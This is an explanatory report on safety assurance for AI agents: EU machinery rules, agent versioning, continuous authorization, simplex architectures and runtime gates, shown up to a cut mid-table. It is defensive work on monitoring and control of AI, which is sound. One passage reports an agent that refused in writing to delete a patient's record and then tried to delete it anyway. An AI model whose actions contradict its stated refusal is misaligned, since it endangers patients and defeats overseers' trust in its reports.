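The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027, a date corrected from 14 January, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. It requires manufacturers to involve an outside assessor, called a notified body, before they sell safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The same applies to such systems when they are built into a machine, but the assessment covers only the embedded system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026).

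The European Union treats conventional safety logic more leniently, listing "logic units to ensure safety functions" separately in Part B. Manufacturers of products on that list can declare compliance themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, as the Commission's Machinery Expert Group (2026) noted in April. This gives manufacturers a practical reason to use fixed logic for a safety function when it is sufficient.

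The European Union's requirements still allow self-evolving systems to change within limits. A machine's control system must not take it beyond its defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operators may alter settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during any learning phase. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how it intends the machine to evolve. The machine must allow its safety-related decisions to be recorded, and people must be able to correct it at any time.

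If the manufacturer chooses type examination, the most common kind of check on a product design, the certificate lasts at most five years. Changes to the approved design that may affect compliance need additional approval. A physical or digital change that the machine's owner makes after purchase counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a hazard or raises a risk, and it makes new protective measures necessary. A software update that makes a machine slightly more dangerous may therefore not qualify.

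The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a company that sells testing and certification, argues that the term also covers models that learned during development and then stayed fixed, because their behaviour still emerged from learning and is therefore hard to predict. This is a good reason to assess frozen models carefully, but a weak reading of the law. A frozen network does not evolve by itself, and Intertek cites no passage that says otherwise. The Commission is preparing a guide that may settle the question, though it won't be legally binding. As of October 2026, the guide's editors had not fully approved the draft about AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

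For some products the answer makes little difference yet. Devices that detect people near a machine are in Part B, so a frozen vision network in such a device would need assessment by a notified body unless harmonised standards covered it. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that no harmonised standards for AI exist under the regulation yet. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed how AI law applies to machinery. EUROGIP explains that the Commission must now write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. A manufacturer certified in 2027 could therefore face new requirements before its certificate expires.

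| Regime | What stays fixed | What may change | What triggers reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, learned systems | The trained model | Operating conditions, within the range considered | A new version, or conditions outside that range |
| EASA, guidance to 2024 | The model, trained before service | Operating conditions, within a defined domain | A retrained model, or signs of drift or worse performance |
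| FDA, device with a change plan | The intended use and the plan | Whatever the plan describes, if it passes the planned tests | A change outside the plan, or to the plan itself |
| European Union, self-evolving safety components | The task, movement space and safety limits | Behaviour within those limits | A relevant design change, an advance in the state of the art, or expiry of the certificate |

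### What can change in a language model agent

All four regimes assume that someone can identify which version of a component is running. This is difficult for a language model agent because so much of its behaviour depends on things outside the operator's code. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, lists changes to the model, prompt, tools, configuration, memory and learned skills, among others. The airline's agent could change in at least five ways without the airline's programmers touching it.

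| What changes | How it might happen | What the airline can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider retires a model, or directs the same name to a newer one | Ask for a specific dated version and test its successor before the switch |
| Prompt | A manager edits the policy text, or a vendor changes its own built-in instructions | Review and number each version, as with code |
| Memory | The agent notes that a supervisor once allowed an exception | Clear the memory after each conversation, or have staff approve entries |
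| Tools | A supplier's update lets the cancellation tool accept partly flown trips | Fix the tool's version and test updates |
| Retrieved text | A search returns a web page that somebody edited yesterday | Restrict searches to reviewed documents |

Such changes can also reduce risk, as happened when Railway extended its deletion delay, but they still leave an operator's earlier tests out of date.

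Pinning the model version is the measure closest to what aviation regulators require, but it deals with only one row of the table. A pinned model also won't receive the provider's latest fixes, a drawback the FAA acknowledges for aircraft. The airline can't freeze the customer's messages, so it has to treat them as inputs and test a wide range of them, including hostile ones.

### Is an agent with frozen weights and a growing memory learned or learning?

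The FAA definitions don't settle this, because the answer depends on where the component ends. Suppose an agent chooses its action as

a = f(w, m, x)

where w stands for the model's weights, m for its memory and x for the current message. If the memory counts as an input, then f never changes and the agent is a learned system. If the memory counts as part of the agent, then the way it responds to a given message changes with every new note, and it is a learning system.

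There is a case for treating memory as an input, since ordinary programs also read stored data and are not considered to be learning. The airline's cancellation rule, for example, looks up booking records that change every minute. But that rule's specification states how each field affects the result, so an engineer can check every relevant combination. A memory of three yes-or-no customer preferences is just as manageable, because it has only eight possible states. A single 100-token note, however, has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible states if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, and any of them might contain something that the model treats as an instruction.

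Customers' messages are also free text, which the airline has to accept in a learned system, but a message normally affects one conversation, while a note in the agent's memory can affect all later ones. If the agent wrongly records that supervisors allow cancellations after check-in, it may repeat the mistake hundreds of times. Tests run with today's memory also can't cover what the agent will write next month. When granting privileges, it is therefore better to treat an agent with lasting free-text memory as a learning system, even if its weights never change.

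Research on self-improving agents supports this view. Shajari describes systems that rewrite their own prompts, skills and memory during use. *Harness-Zero*, one of the studies Shajari cites, trains behaviour that came from the software around a model into the model's weights, so the model keeps the behaviour without that software. If the same behaviour can come from either the software or the weights, a rule that covers only the weights will miss it when it comes from the software.

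The airline can avoid the problem by making its agent a learned system again. It could clear the memory after each conversation, or collect proposed notes and release them in batches after testing, much as the FAA expects developers to do with data recorded in flight. A change plan like the FDA's could list the kinds of notes the agent may add, such as seat preferences, and exclude anything about who is entitled to cancel.

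### Tying authority to current evidence

In November 2026, Shajari proposed a way to let agents change while limiting what they may do until the evidence catches up. Under this scheme, called assurance-conditioned continuous authorization, an agent's privileges depend on what its operator can currently show about it. It works in these steps:

1. The operator sets a ceiling, the most the agent may ever do.
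2. The system keeps a record of evidence, such as test results, and of the conditions each item depends on. An item counts only if it is both valid (for example, it hasn't expired) and applicable to the agent and its surroundings as they are now.
3. The evidence that counts supports claims about the agent, and a written policy turns those claims into permissions, spending limits and requirements for human approval, all within the ceiling.
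4. When something changes, the system re-examines only the evidence that depended on it. If the agent's authority changes as a result, a counter called the authority epoch goes up by one.
5. A checkpoint next to the system being acted on rejects any action approved under an earlier epoch.

Shajari gives the example of a trading agent whose order is approved in epoch 41 and waits in a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, which starts epoch 42. The checkpoint rejects the queued order, and the agent has to ask again under the new limit. The limit can fall even if the agent has not changed. A market crash might make evidence from calm markets inapplicable, and the agent might then need human approval for each trade until somebody produced better evidence.

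If the provider replaced version A of the airline's model with version B, the test results for version A would still be valid for that version but would not apply to version B. The agent could then only recommend cancellations, not cancel bookings itself, until version B passed the tests.

The parts of the scheme that compare version numbers, dates and limits could work today, because ordinary code can make those comparisons. Shajari ran scenario tests with a trading profile and a simulated broker, in which the software cut and restored authority as intended and rejected outdated orders. The tests covered one setting and did not establish whether the rules give agents the right amount of authority. Shajari does not claim that the rules prevent harm.

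The system can react only to changes it can detect. If a provider altered a hosted model without changing its name, the old evidence would remain in force. Regular test conversations might reveal a large change in behaviour, but they could easily miss a rare new error.

Changes to the agent's memory are harder to handle. If the old evidence stops applying whenever the agent adds a note, the airline's agent will lose its cancellation privilege after almost every conversation, and the airline can't rerun its tests that often. If new notes never count as a change, the scheme gives no protection against what the agent learns. The operator could set a threshold, such as a retest after every 500 notes, but a single bad note can cause harm before the next retest. Until somebody finds a reliable way to tell which notes matter, approving them in batches is safer.

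Like any gate, the checkpoint must be impossible to bypass, so it has to hold the credential itself. It must also check authority and act in a single step, because authority could otherwise change between the two. Shajari accepts that the guarantee depends on how the target system commits changes. A cancellation in the airline's own database is straightforward, because the database can check the epoch and cancel the booking in one transaction.

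The scheme also needs a fallback for actions that are already under way. If the plant agent loses its authority while the valve is open, rejecting its next command doesn't close the valve. Each setting could expire after a few minutes unless the agent renews it, but some other component would then have to choose the next setting.

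## Simplex architectures: a verified controller that can take over

In a simplex architecture, a verified baseline controller takes over the valve when the plant agent loses its authority. It steps in before the agent, which is unverified, can make an accident unavoidable. The operator needs strong evidence about the baseline controller and the code that decides when to switch, but much less about the agent. This also makes it easier to change the agent after approval, because the evidence about the baseline controller and the switching code still holds.

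### From factory upgrades to unverified controllers

The design began as a way to upgrade factory software without stopping the factory. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose research department had found a way to improve its product. The line manager refused to install the change because the last attempt to modify the control code had shut down the process, and the technician who wrote the code had left.

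Extra computers didn't solve this, because computers running the same program have the same bugs. If they run different versions and vote, upgrading a minority of them has no effect, and upgrading a majority lets any new bug affect the output. Sha and colleagues instead let two programs give different outputs, as long as both keep the plant within the same safety limits. The new program runs the plant, and a trusted one takes over if the new one goes wrong. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with an inverted pendulum, an upright rod that falls over unless a computer keeps correcting it. Audience members could edit the control software while it ran and insert any bug. They report that these edits could improve the balancing but not degrade it.

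Sha presented the idea more generally in 2001, in a paper called *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. The design has three parts:

- The advanced controller does the job well, but nobody has verified it. In the tank example, this is the language model agent.
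- The baseline controller keeps the system safe, perhaps with worse performance, and engineers have verified it.
- The decision module chooses which controller's command reaches the equipment. Engineers have to verify this too.

### One control cycle

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, set out the procedure that the decision module repeats at every check. For the tank, it would work like this:

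1. The module reads the water level and the position of the valve.
2. The agent proposes a valve setting.
3. The module uses a model of the tank to predict the state at the next check if it carries out the proposal.
4. If the baseline could still prevent an overflow from that predicted state, the module sends the agent's setting to the valve. If not, it sends the baseline's.

The proof starts with the tank in a state from which the baseline can keep it safe. The module accepts a proposal only if it leads to another such state, and the baseline's command always leads to one. The tank is therefore in such a state at every later check, whatever the agent proposes. This proof assumes that the sensors are accurate, that the valve responds as expected and that the agent has no other route to the valve.

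### The recoverable set

The recoverable set is the set of states from which the baseline can keep the system safe. It excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, but no braking system can stop it in time.

A recoverable set contains no accident states, and the baseline controller never takes the system out of it. *Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, calculates one for a small wheeled rover whose baseline brakes as hard as it can. At speed v and maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. Its top speed is 0.8 m/s and its maximum deceleration is 1.6 m/s², so it needs at most 0.2 m. The paper adds a 0.2 m safety distance and 0.01 m for gaps between the sensors, so at top speed the rover is recoverable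 only if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 m away.

For more complicated systems, engineers can sometimes describe a recoverable set with a Lyapunov function. This is a formula for a quantity, similar to energy, that keeps falling while the baseline is in control. If the quantity starts below some value, it stays below it, so the system can't leave the set of states below that value. Often the formula is quadratic and the set has the form

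xᵀPx ≤ 1

where x is the list of state variables and P is a matrix of fixed numbers. This set is an ellipse for two variables and an ellipsoid for more. It has to fit inside the safety limits.

In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, an object has position x₁ and speed x₂, and both must stay between −1 and 1. The baseline accelerates it by −x₁ − x₂, which pulls it towards the centre and slows it down. The Lyapunov function is

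V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂²

Under the baseline, V changes at the rate −0.2x₁² − 2x₂². This is negative unless the object is at rest in the centre, so an object that starts with V ≤ 1 never leaves the ellipse. An object at position 0.9 moving outwards at speed 0.9 is within both limits but will overshoot. The ellipse excludes this state, since V is about 2.0. It also excludes some harmless states. For an object at rest at position 0.95, V is 1.08, so the module would take control from the advanced controller even though the baseline could easily bring the object back.

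Lyapunov functions are hard to find for large systems. The module can instead simulate the baseline at each check, starting from the state that the agent's command would produce. It accepts the command if the simulated system stays within the limits until it reaches a state where it can remain safely, such as being parked. If wind or noisy sensors make the outcome uncertain, the module calculates the reachable set, which contains every state the system might be in at each moment. All of those states have to be within the limits. This approach takes more computation at run time, and predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go.

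### When the baseline has to close the valve

Suppose the tank overflows at 10 m. With the valve fully open and nobody drawing water, the level rises by 0.5 m per minute. The module checks once a minute, and the baseline closes the valve steadily over 2 minutes.

At each check, the module has to allow for two rises. The agent might fill the tank at the full rate until the next check, which would add 0.5 m. If the baseline then took over, the inflow would fall steadily from the full rate to zero. It would average 0.25 m per minute for 2 minutes, which adds another 0.5 m. The agent may therefore keep control for another cycle only if the level is at most

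10 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 9.0 m

If the module checks every 3 minutes, the agent could add 1.5 m between checks, so the limit falls to 8.0 m. If the sensor may read 0.2 m too low, either limit falls by another 0.2 m.

| Time between checks | Limit with an accurate sensor | Limit with a sensor error of 0.2 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 9.0 m | 8.8 m |
| 3 minutes | 8.0 m | 7.8 m |

In the worst case the water just reaches the brim, so a real design would need a further margin. The limits also depend on the rate of 0.5 m per minute, so they will be wrong if somebody installs a larger pump, even though the code and the agent haven't changed.

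The module can give the agent more freedom if it also uses the valve's position. A valve that is a fraction p open and closes at constant speed takes 2p minutes to close, during which the level rises another 0.5p² m. If the valve is half open and the agent asks to leave it there, the level will rise by 0.25 m before the next check and by up to 0.125 m during closing, so the module can allow this at any level up to 9.625 m. However, safety then depends on a second sensor.

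Closing the valve prevents an overflow, but the tank may then run dry. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which deal with an emergency and hand back control as soon as they can, from reversionary controllers, which keep doing the job less efficiently. A tank that supplies a hospital needs a reversionary baseline, such as an ordinary level controller that keeps the water at 7 m.

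If that controller does the job well enough, the operator doesn't need the agent. Hobbs and colleagues advise against this kind of architecture when a simple controller can meet the requirements. The extra components cost money, can fail and give attackers more targets. A simplex architecture is therefore worth considering only if the agent achieves something valuable that the baseline can't, such as filling the tank before a peak in demand.

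### Handing control back

In early simplex systems, the baseline kept control until a person re-enabled the advanced controller. Automatic return is more convenient, but if the tank's module takes control above 9.0 m and returns it at 8.99 m, the valve may open and close repeatedly. Engineers therefore set a stricter condition for returning control. Phan and colleagues' rover brakes if its next step would leave it too close to an obstacle, which at top speed means less than 0.41 m. It returns control to the advanced controller only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away.

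Their design, Neural Simplex, also retrains the advanced controller, a neural network, after a takeover. While the baseline drives, the network still generates commands. The software simulates each one instead of executing it, and penalizes the network for any that would have taken the rover out of the recoverable set. Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 starting positions, and the baseline had to take over in 456 of those runs. They then tested the network without the baseline from another 1,000 positions. Before retraining, it gave an unrecoverable command in 100 runs and reached its target in 865. After retraining, it gave an unrecoverable command in 8 runs and reached its target in 970. But the obstacles were in the same places throughout, so part of the improvement may be specific to that course.

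Phan and colleagues also compared ways of training networks to balance an inverted pendulum. During training, they replaced every unrecoverable command with a recoverable one. Networks that learned only from the replacements gave an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalized for their own unrecoverable commands gave none. A safety mechanism that silently corrects an agent during training may therefore produce an agent that can't work without it.

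A network that retrains in service is a learning system in the FAA's terms, so nobody can assess each new version before it acts. Under Neural Simplex, if a new version were worse, the decision module would switch to the baseline more often, but the network couldn't take the system out of the recoverable set. This is a good reason to allow learning for some privileges, as long as the learning process can't alter the baseline, the decision module or the model of the plant.

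### Checking the baseline's plan at run time

It can be hard to verify that a baseline is safe from every state the agent might reach. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that doesn't require a verified baseline. At each step, the baseline writes a plan that starts with the agent's proposed command and ends somewhere safe. For a self-driving car, the plan might be to make the proposed lane change, then pull over and stop. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the module carries out the first command and stores the rest. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the module continues with the plan it stored earlier.

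The system therefore always has a safe plan that the module has already checked, provided that it had one at the start. Mehmood and colleagues prove that this keeps the system safe even if both controllers are faulty, as long as the module and the model of the system are correct. They also prove that the module never overrides the agent if the agent's commands are all recoverable and the other controller and the module work perfectly. The second proof matters because a module that rejected every proposal would also keep the system safe.

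In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues tested the method on simulated F-16s that had to cross a circle from different sides while staying at least 1,500 feet apart. The baseline used neural networks derived from a drone collision avoidance system designed for two aircraft.

| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
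|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe by themselves but sent the aircraft on much wider detours than necessary. Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft closer to their intended routes because it intervened only when separation was at risk.

These results come from simulations in which the module had a perfect model of the aircraft. Computing time could also be a problem in practice. On a laptop, the software simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. A new decision was due every 2 seconds, so one processor could simulate only about 7 seconds of flight for each of 15 aircraft in that time. A 90-degree turn takes 30 seconds at the networks' fastest turning rate, 3 degrees per second, so a real system would need faster code or more processors.

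Sheikhi and colleagues also found that an override can be too broad. In simulations of robots crossing a circle, the first version of the module sent every robot back to its stored plan if any two were likely to collide. With 13 robots, none reached its target. When the module overrode robots one at a time until the combined plan was safe, about 94% succeeded. With 16 robots, the figure fell to 59%. An operator with many agents should likewise design the module to override only the agent that causes a problem, if the others can safely continue.

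### Altering a command as little as possible

The decision module in a simplex architecture makes an abrupt choice between two commands. A filter instead changes the agent's command by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe. One common method uses a control barrier function h(x), which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter requires

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function and α(0) = 0. The system may approach the edge quickly when it is far away, but it has to slow down as it gets closer, and at the edge it may not move outwards at all. Among the commands that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the agent's request.

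For the tank, let h = 10 − L, where L is the level in metres. With the valve a fraction p open, the level rises by up to 0.5p per minute. If α(h) = 0.5h, the condition becomes

p ≤ 10 − L

Below 9.0 m, the agent can choose any setting. At 9.4 m, the filter would reduce a request for 80% to 60% but leave a request for 40% unchanged. The valve never has to close faster than its normal speed, which is half its range per minute. This assumes that the filter adjusts the valve continuously. If it checked only once a minute, it would have to start reducing the flow earlier.

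Filters suit systems in which sudden changes would wear out equipment or upset passengers. But they require an accurate formula for how each command affects the system, and Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller in case the filter finds no acceptable command. The Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech, lets members of the public control its robots over the internet. Its staff can't verify every program people submit, so a barrier filter keeps the robots from colliding and otherwise follows each program as closely as it can.

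When a system has a limited number of states and actions, engineers can use a shield. They start with a formal rule, such as "the lift never moves with its doors open", and mark every state that breaks it. They then mark any state from which every action could lead to a marked state, and repeat this until they find no more. During operation, the shield replaces any action that could lead to a marked state. This method suits machines with clear modes, but the number of states grows very quickly as engineers add variables.

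A related design, the reference governor, changes the target instead of the command, so it suits a tank where the level controller holds the action privilege and the agent only advises. If the agent asked for a level of 9.9 m, the governor might lower the target to 9.2 m.

### The ground-collision system on the F-16

The same architecture can protect against human error. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which had entered service on the jets in autumn 2014, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

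In simplex terms, the pilot is the advanced controller, and the baseline controller flies one fixed manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and then pulling up at five times the force of gravity. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take during that manoeuvre and compares it with a map of the terrain. It takes over and flies the manoeuvre when the predicted path, with a safety buffer, would meet the ground.

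The design's priorities were, in order, to do no harm, to avoid interfering with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. The system therefore doesn't act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed, and pilots can interrupt it or turn it off. The designers worried about false alarms because, as one pilot warned, a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, test pilots flew towards the ground and recovered at the last moment they found comfortable. From the results, engineers decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to start a recovery.

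The 2016 rescue shows that a simple, fixed manoeuvre can save an aircraft from a failure that its main controller couldn't correct. Judging the system's reliability would also require counting the crashes it failed to prevent and its false alarms.

These priorities wouldn't suit every system. When Auto GCAS doesn't intervene because a sensor has failed, a trained pilot is usually still flying the aircraft. The tank would be left with only an unverified agent, so the baseline should close the valve if the level sensor fails. An unnecessary closure also does much less harm than an unnecessary pull-up.

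### Can a baseline justify a lower assurance level for the agent?

If the baseline prevents the worst outcomes, a developer might argue that the advanced controller needs less evidence. Hobbs and colleagues describe simplex designs as a near-term route to certification for controllers that nobody can verify with existing methods. In 2017 ASTM International, a standards organization, published F3269, a standard for such designs on unmanned aircraft. The second edition, published in 2021, also allows other kinds of filter.

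The 2017 standard allows a system to have several baselines, for example to avoid the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. These can conflict. One experimental design deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so it might enter a no-fly zone to avoid a hill. A baseline that considers all the dangers together can find better manoeuvres, but takes much more time and money to develop. In either case, the developer has to verify that the system makes the right choice when it risks breaking two limits at once.

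The argument for a lower level is sound if it covers one hazard at a time. Suppose an overflow from the hospital's tank could kill patients. The baseline, the decision module, and the sensors and valve they use then need the evidence appropriate to that hazard. If the agent can't bypass or alter them, it can't cause an overflow by itself, and it needs only the level required by the other hazards it could cause. But if an empty tank would also endanger patients and the baseline prevents only overflows, the developer still needs strong evidence that the agent won't let the tank run dry. The developer also has to consider how often the agent will force the baseline to act, since the baseline's equipment can fail. Hobbs and colleagues similarly regard these architectures as a way to increase confidence in safety, not as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

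### What carries over to language model agents

Robots are the easiest case, because a safety filter works the same way whether a person, a neural network or a language model chooses the commands. Hobbs and colleagues describe a layered design for drones, with separate monitors and backups for the mission plan, route, guidance and basic stability. A language model could plan the mission while the lower layers prevented crashes, but those layers wouldn't check what the mission was for. If a model sent a hospital robot to the wrong room with a patient's medicine, a barrier function would prevent collisions on the way but wouldn't correct the destination.

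Agents that act only on software are harder to protect. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) names simplex as a relevant model but describes its use with language model agents as "non-trivial" and an open question. Yu and colleagues asked several agents to delete a patient's record "just for fun". In one run, the agent refused in writing, then read the database and tried to run code that would remove the record. A decision module therefore has to examine an agent's actions and can't rely on what the agent writes about them. The paper proposes a supervision layer that does this, and it caught the violations when the recorded failures were replayed. The tests covered only four tasks and used older models, such as GPT-4o, so the results are weak evidence of how often current agents behave this way.

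Software often has no equivalent of the tank's rising water level, which gives the module time to act. The PocketOS database went from normal operation to deletion with one command. For systems that move in distinct steps, Sha and colleagues' 1995 report defines the safety margin as the smallest number of hazardous states between normal operation and an accident. Its example is a childproof medicine bottle, whose cap has to be pushed down before it will turn. By this measure, Railway's older programming interface had a margin of zero. Operators can sometimes create a recoverable set where none existed. Railway did this when it extended its 48-hour delay to that interface, adding an intermediate state, "scheduled for deletion", from which a simple program or a person can still recover the data.

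The baseline also needs a safe state. For a single cancellation, the airline can leave the booking as it is. But suppose the agent is moving a passenger to another flight and has cancelled the old seat but not yet booked the new one. If the baseline only stops the agent, the passenger has no seat. The baseline would have to restore the old booking or finish the new one, and either may be impossible if the flights have filled up. The airline could avoid this by having its software reserve the new seat before releasing the old one.

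A Simplex architecture can sometimes handle actions that nobody can undo. Phan and colleagues also tested Neural Simplex on a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with diabetes. The baseline can only turn off the pump, because it can't remove insulin from the body. So before each dose, the module simulates how the patient's blood sugar would change if the pump delivered the dose and then stopped. This works because researchers have equations for how the body responds to insulin. The airline has no such equations for how a customer will respond to a misleading email, and it can't recall the email.

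Some software tasks suit a simplex architecture. For example, an agent could sort a list of passengers by any method. Ordinary code can check that the result is in order and contains the same names, and a simple verified program can sort the list again if the check fails. The mistake doesn't affect the passengers before it is corrected. When a wrong action would take effect immediately and no baseline controller could repair it, the operator needs a gate, which checks the action before it runs.

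## Runtime gates on individual actions

Computer security has relied on gates for decades, and its researchers worked out early what makes a gate trustworthy and which rules it can enforce.

### The reference monitor

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Many of them could run programs they had written, so someone with a legitimate account might write a program to read other people's files. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor. This component checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. It has three requirements:

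- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every attempt passes through it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A language model agent resembles the program in that scenario because it has a legitimate account and nobody can be sure what it will do next. The airline's agent must therefore be unable to edit the gate's rules or to reach the bookings without going through the gate, for example by using a database password in a file it can read.

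Anderson describes a Honeywell system that failed these requirements. Its hardware kept each program inside its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write files, and the hardware suspended its check while most of the operating system ran. The operating system could count as the monitor, but it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. If experts hired to attack the system failed to break in, the owner still didn't know whether it was secure. Surviving a week of hostile testing doesn't show that an agent is secure either.

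The reference monitor also relies on something else to establish who the user is, so a gate can apply the cancellation policy correctly and still cancel a booking for an impostor.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and can only halt it before a forbidden one. They can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. Let σ be a sequence of steps and Γ the set of all sequences that obey the rule. Γ is a safety property if, for every σ outside Γ, there is a step i such that

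σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ for every continuation τ

where σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ. In other words, whenever a program breaks the rule, it does so at an identifiable step, and nothing it does later can repair the breach.

"Never cancel a partly flown booking" is a safety property, but "every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets it" isn't. The refund could still arrive however long the customer has waited, so the monitor can't identify a step that breaks the rule, and halting the program would only make the refund less likely. Schneider gives the similar example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before providing the service, but it can't make the seller provide it.

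Adding a deadline doesn't solve this. The airline promises refunds within seven business days, which is a safety property because the airline has clearly broken the promise if it hasn't issued the refund by the eighth day. But a monitor still can't enforce it, because halting the program doesn't stop the deadline from passing.

When a gate rejects an action, it normally reports the rejection to the agent, which can then try something else. Schneider found that allowing such retries doesn't widen the range of rules a monitor can enforce. A gate can therefore prevent forbidden cancellations, but it can't ensure that the agent makes a permitted cancellation when a customer asks for one.

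Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that a monitor can enforce more policies if it can hold back actions or add its own. For example, when the airline's agent moves a passenger to another flight, the monitor could hold back the cancellation of the old seat until the agent has booked the new one.

A monitor could enforce any safety property by blocking everything, so Ligatti and colleagues use two criteria. A monitor is sound if everything it lets through satisfies the property, and transparent if it leaves permissible behaviour unchanged. A gate that blocks permissible actions may be sound, but it isn't transparent.

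### The airline's cancellation rule as code

In the terms that Reddy and colleagues use, a gate is a function

g(tool, arguments, recorded state) → allow or reject

For a cancellation, the tool is the cancellation command, the argument is the reservation number, and the recorded state is the airline's database. The benchmark's own paper, *τ²-Bench* (2025), gives the full policy, which fixes the current time at 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024. The agent may not cancel a trip if the passenger has flown any part of it. Otherwise it may cancel if at least one of four conditions holds, which gives the formula

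allow = not F and (R or C or B or (I and H))

| Symbol | Condition | Where the gate can find the answer |
|---|---|---|
| F | The passenger has flown part of the trip | Flight dates and status |
| R | The customer booked within the last 24 hours | Creation time of the reservation |
| C | The airline cancelled the flight | The airline's operations records |
| B | The booking is in business class | Cabin class |
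| I | The customer bought travel insurance | Reservation |
| H | The insurance covers the reason, which must be health or weather | Only the customer's word |

At 3 p.m. on 15 May, the gate would allow cancellation of an uninsured economy booking made at 4 p.m. on 14 May, but reject cancellation of one made at 2 p.m. that day. It would allow cancellation of a business class booking made in March, unless the passenger had already taken the outbound flight. The six conditions have 64 combinations, so an engineer can test them all. The rule allows 29 of the 64.

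The first five conditions are state-decidable if the airline connects the gate to the right records, because code can settle them without interpreting anything. The sixth isn't, because the reservation doesn't contain the reason and the agent has to ask the customer for it. If the agent passes the gate a field that contains "illness", the gate can check that the word is there but not whether anyone is ill. Treating H as always false would block customers who are ill. The airline could instead send these cases to staff or require a document that another system can verify.

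Treating H as always true would let every insured customer cancel for any reason. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) includes a version of the policy, rewritten as instructions for a model, that contains this error. The rewritten policy lets the agent cancel any insured economy booking that the passenger hasn't started to use, whatever the reason. It differs from the original in only one of the 64 combinations, but that combination covers every insured economy passenger who changes their mind.

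### What the gates changed

Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates by hand. One applied the cancellation policy, one checked baggage charges, one stopped changes to the number of passengers, and one required the agent to read a record before changing it. They ran GPT-4o mini, a small, inexpensive model, five times on each of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, with and without the gates. A second model played the customer.

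Without the gates, the agent completed 74 of 250 attempts correctly (29.6%). In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error. With the gates, successes rose to 105 (42.0%), and the share of tasks the agent completed on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. A replication with 15 new runs of each task gave almost the same gain in successes, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

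The gates could affect an attempt only by rejecting a call, so most of the gain should come from tasks where they did. Success rose by 19.2 percentage points on the 26 tasks where a gate rejected at least one call. It rose by 5.0 points on the other 24, which could be chance. Weighted by the number of tasks, the first group accounts for about 10 of the 12.4 points gained overall.

SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark* describes a task in which a customer claims to have booked that morning, but the record shows that the booking was 13 days old. Agents with gates handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while each version without them succeeded at most once in 16. The gate read the booking date from the record, so the customer's claim didn't affect its decision.

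However, the agent can't tell from a rejection how to finish the job. In another task, the same gate kept blocking the agent, which failed all five attempts. An operator should therefore limit how many times an agent can retry before a person takes over.

Reddy and colleagues also checked each rejection against the benchmark's correct solution, this time for a set of five gates.

| Gate | Rejections | Correct rejections | Precision |
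|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation policy | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% |
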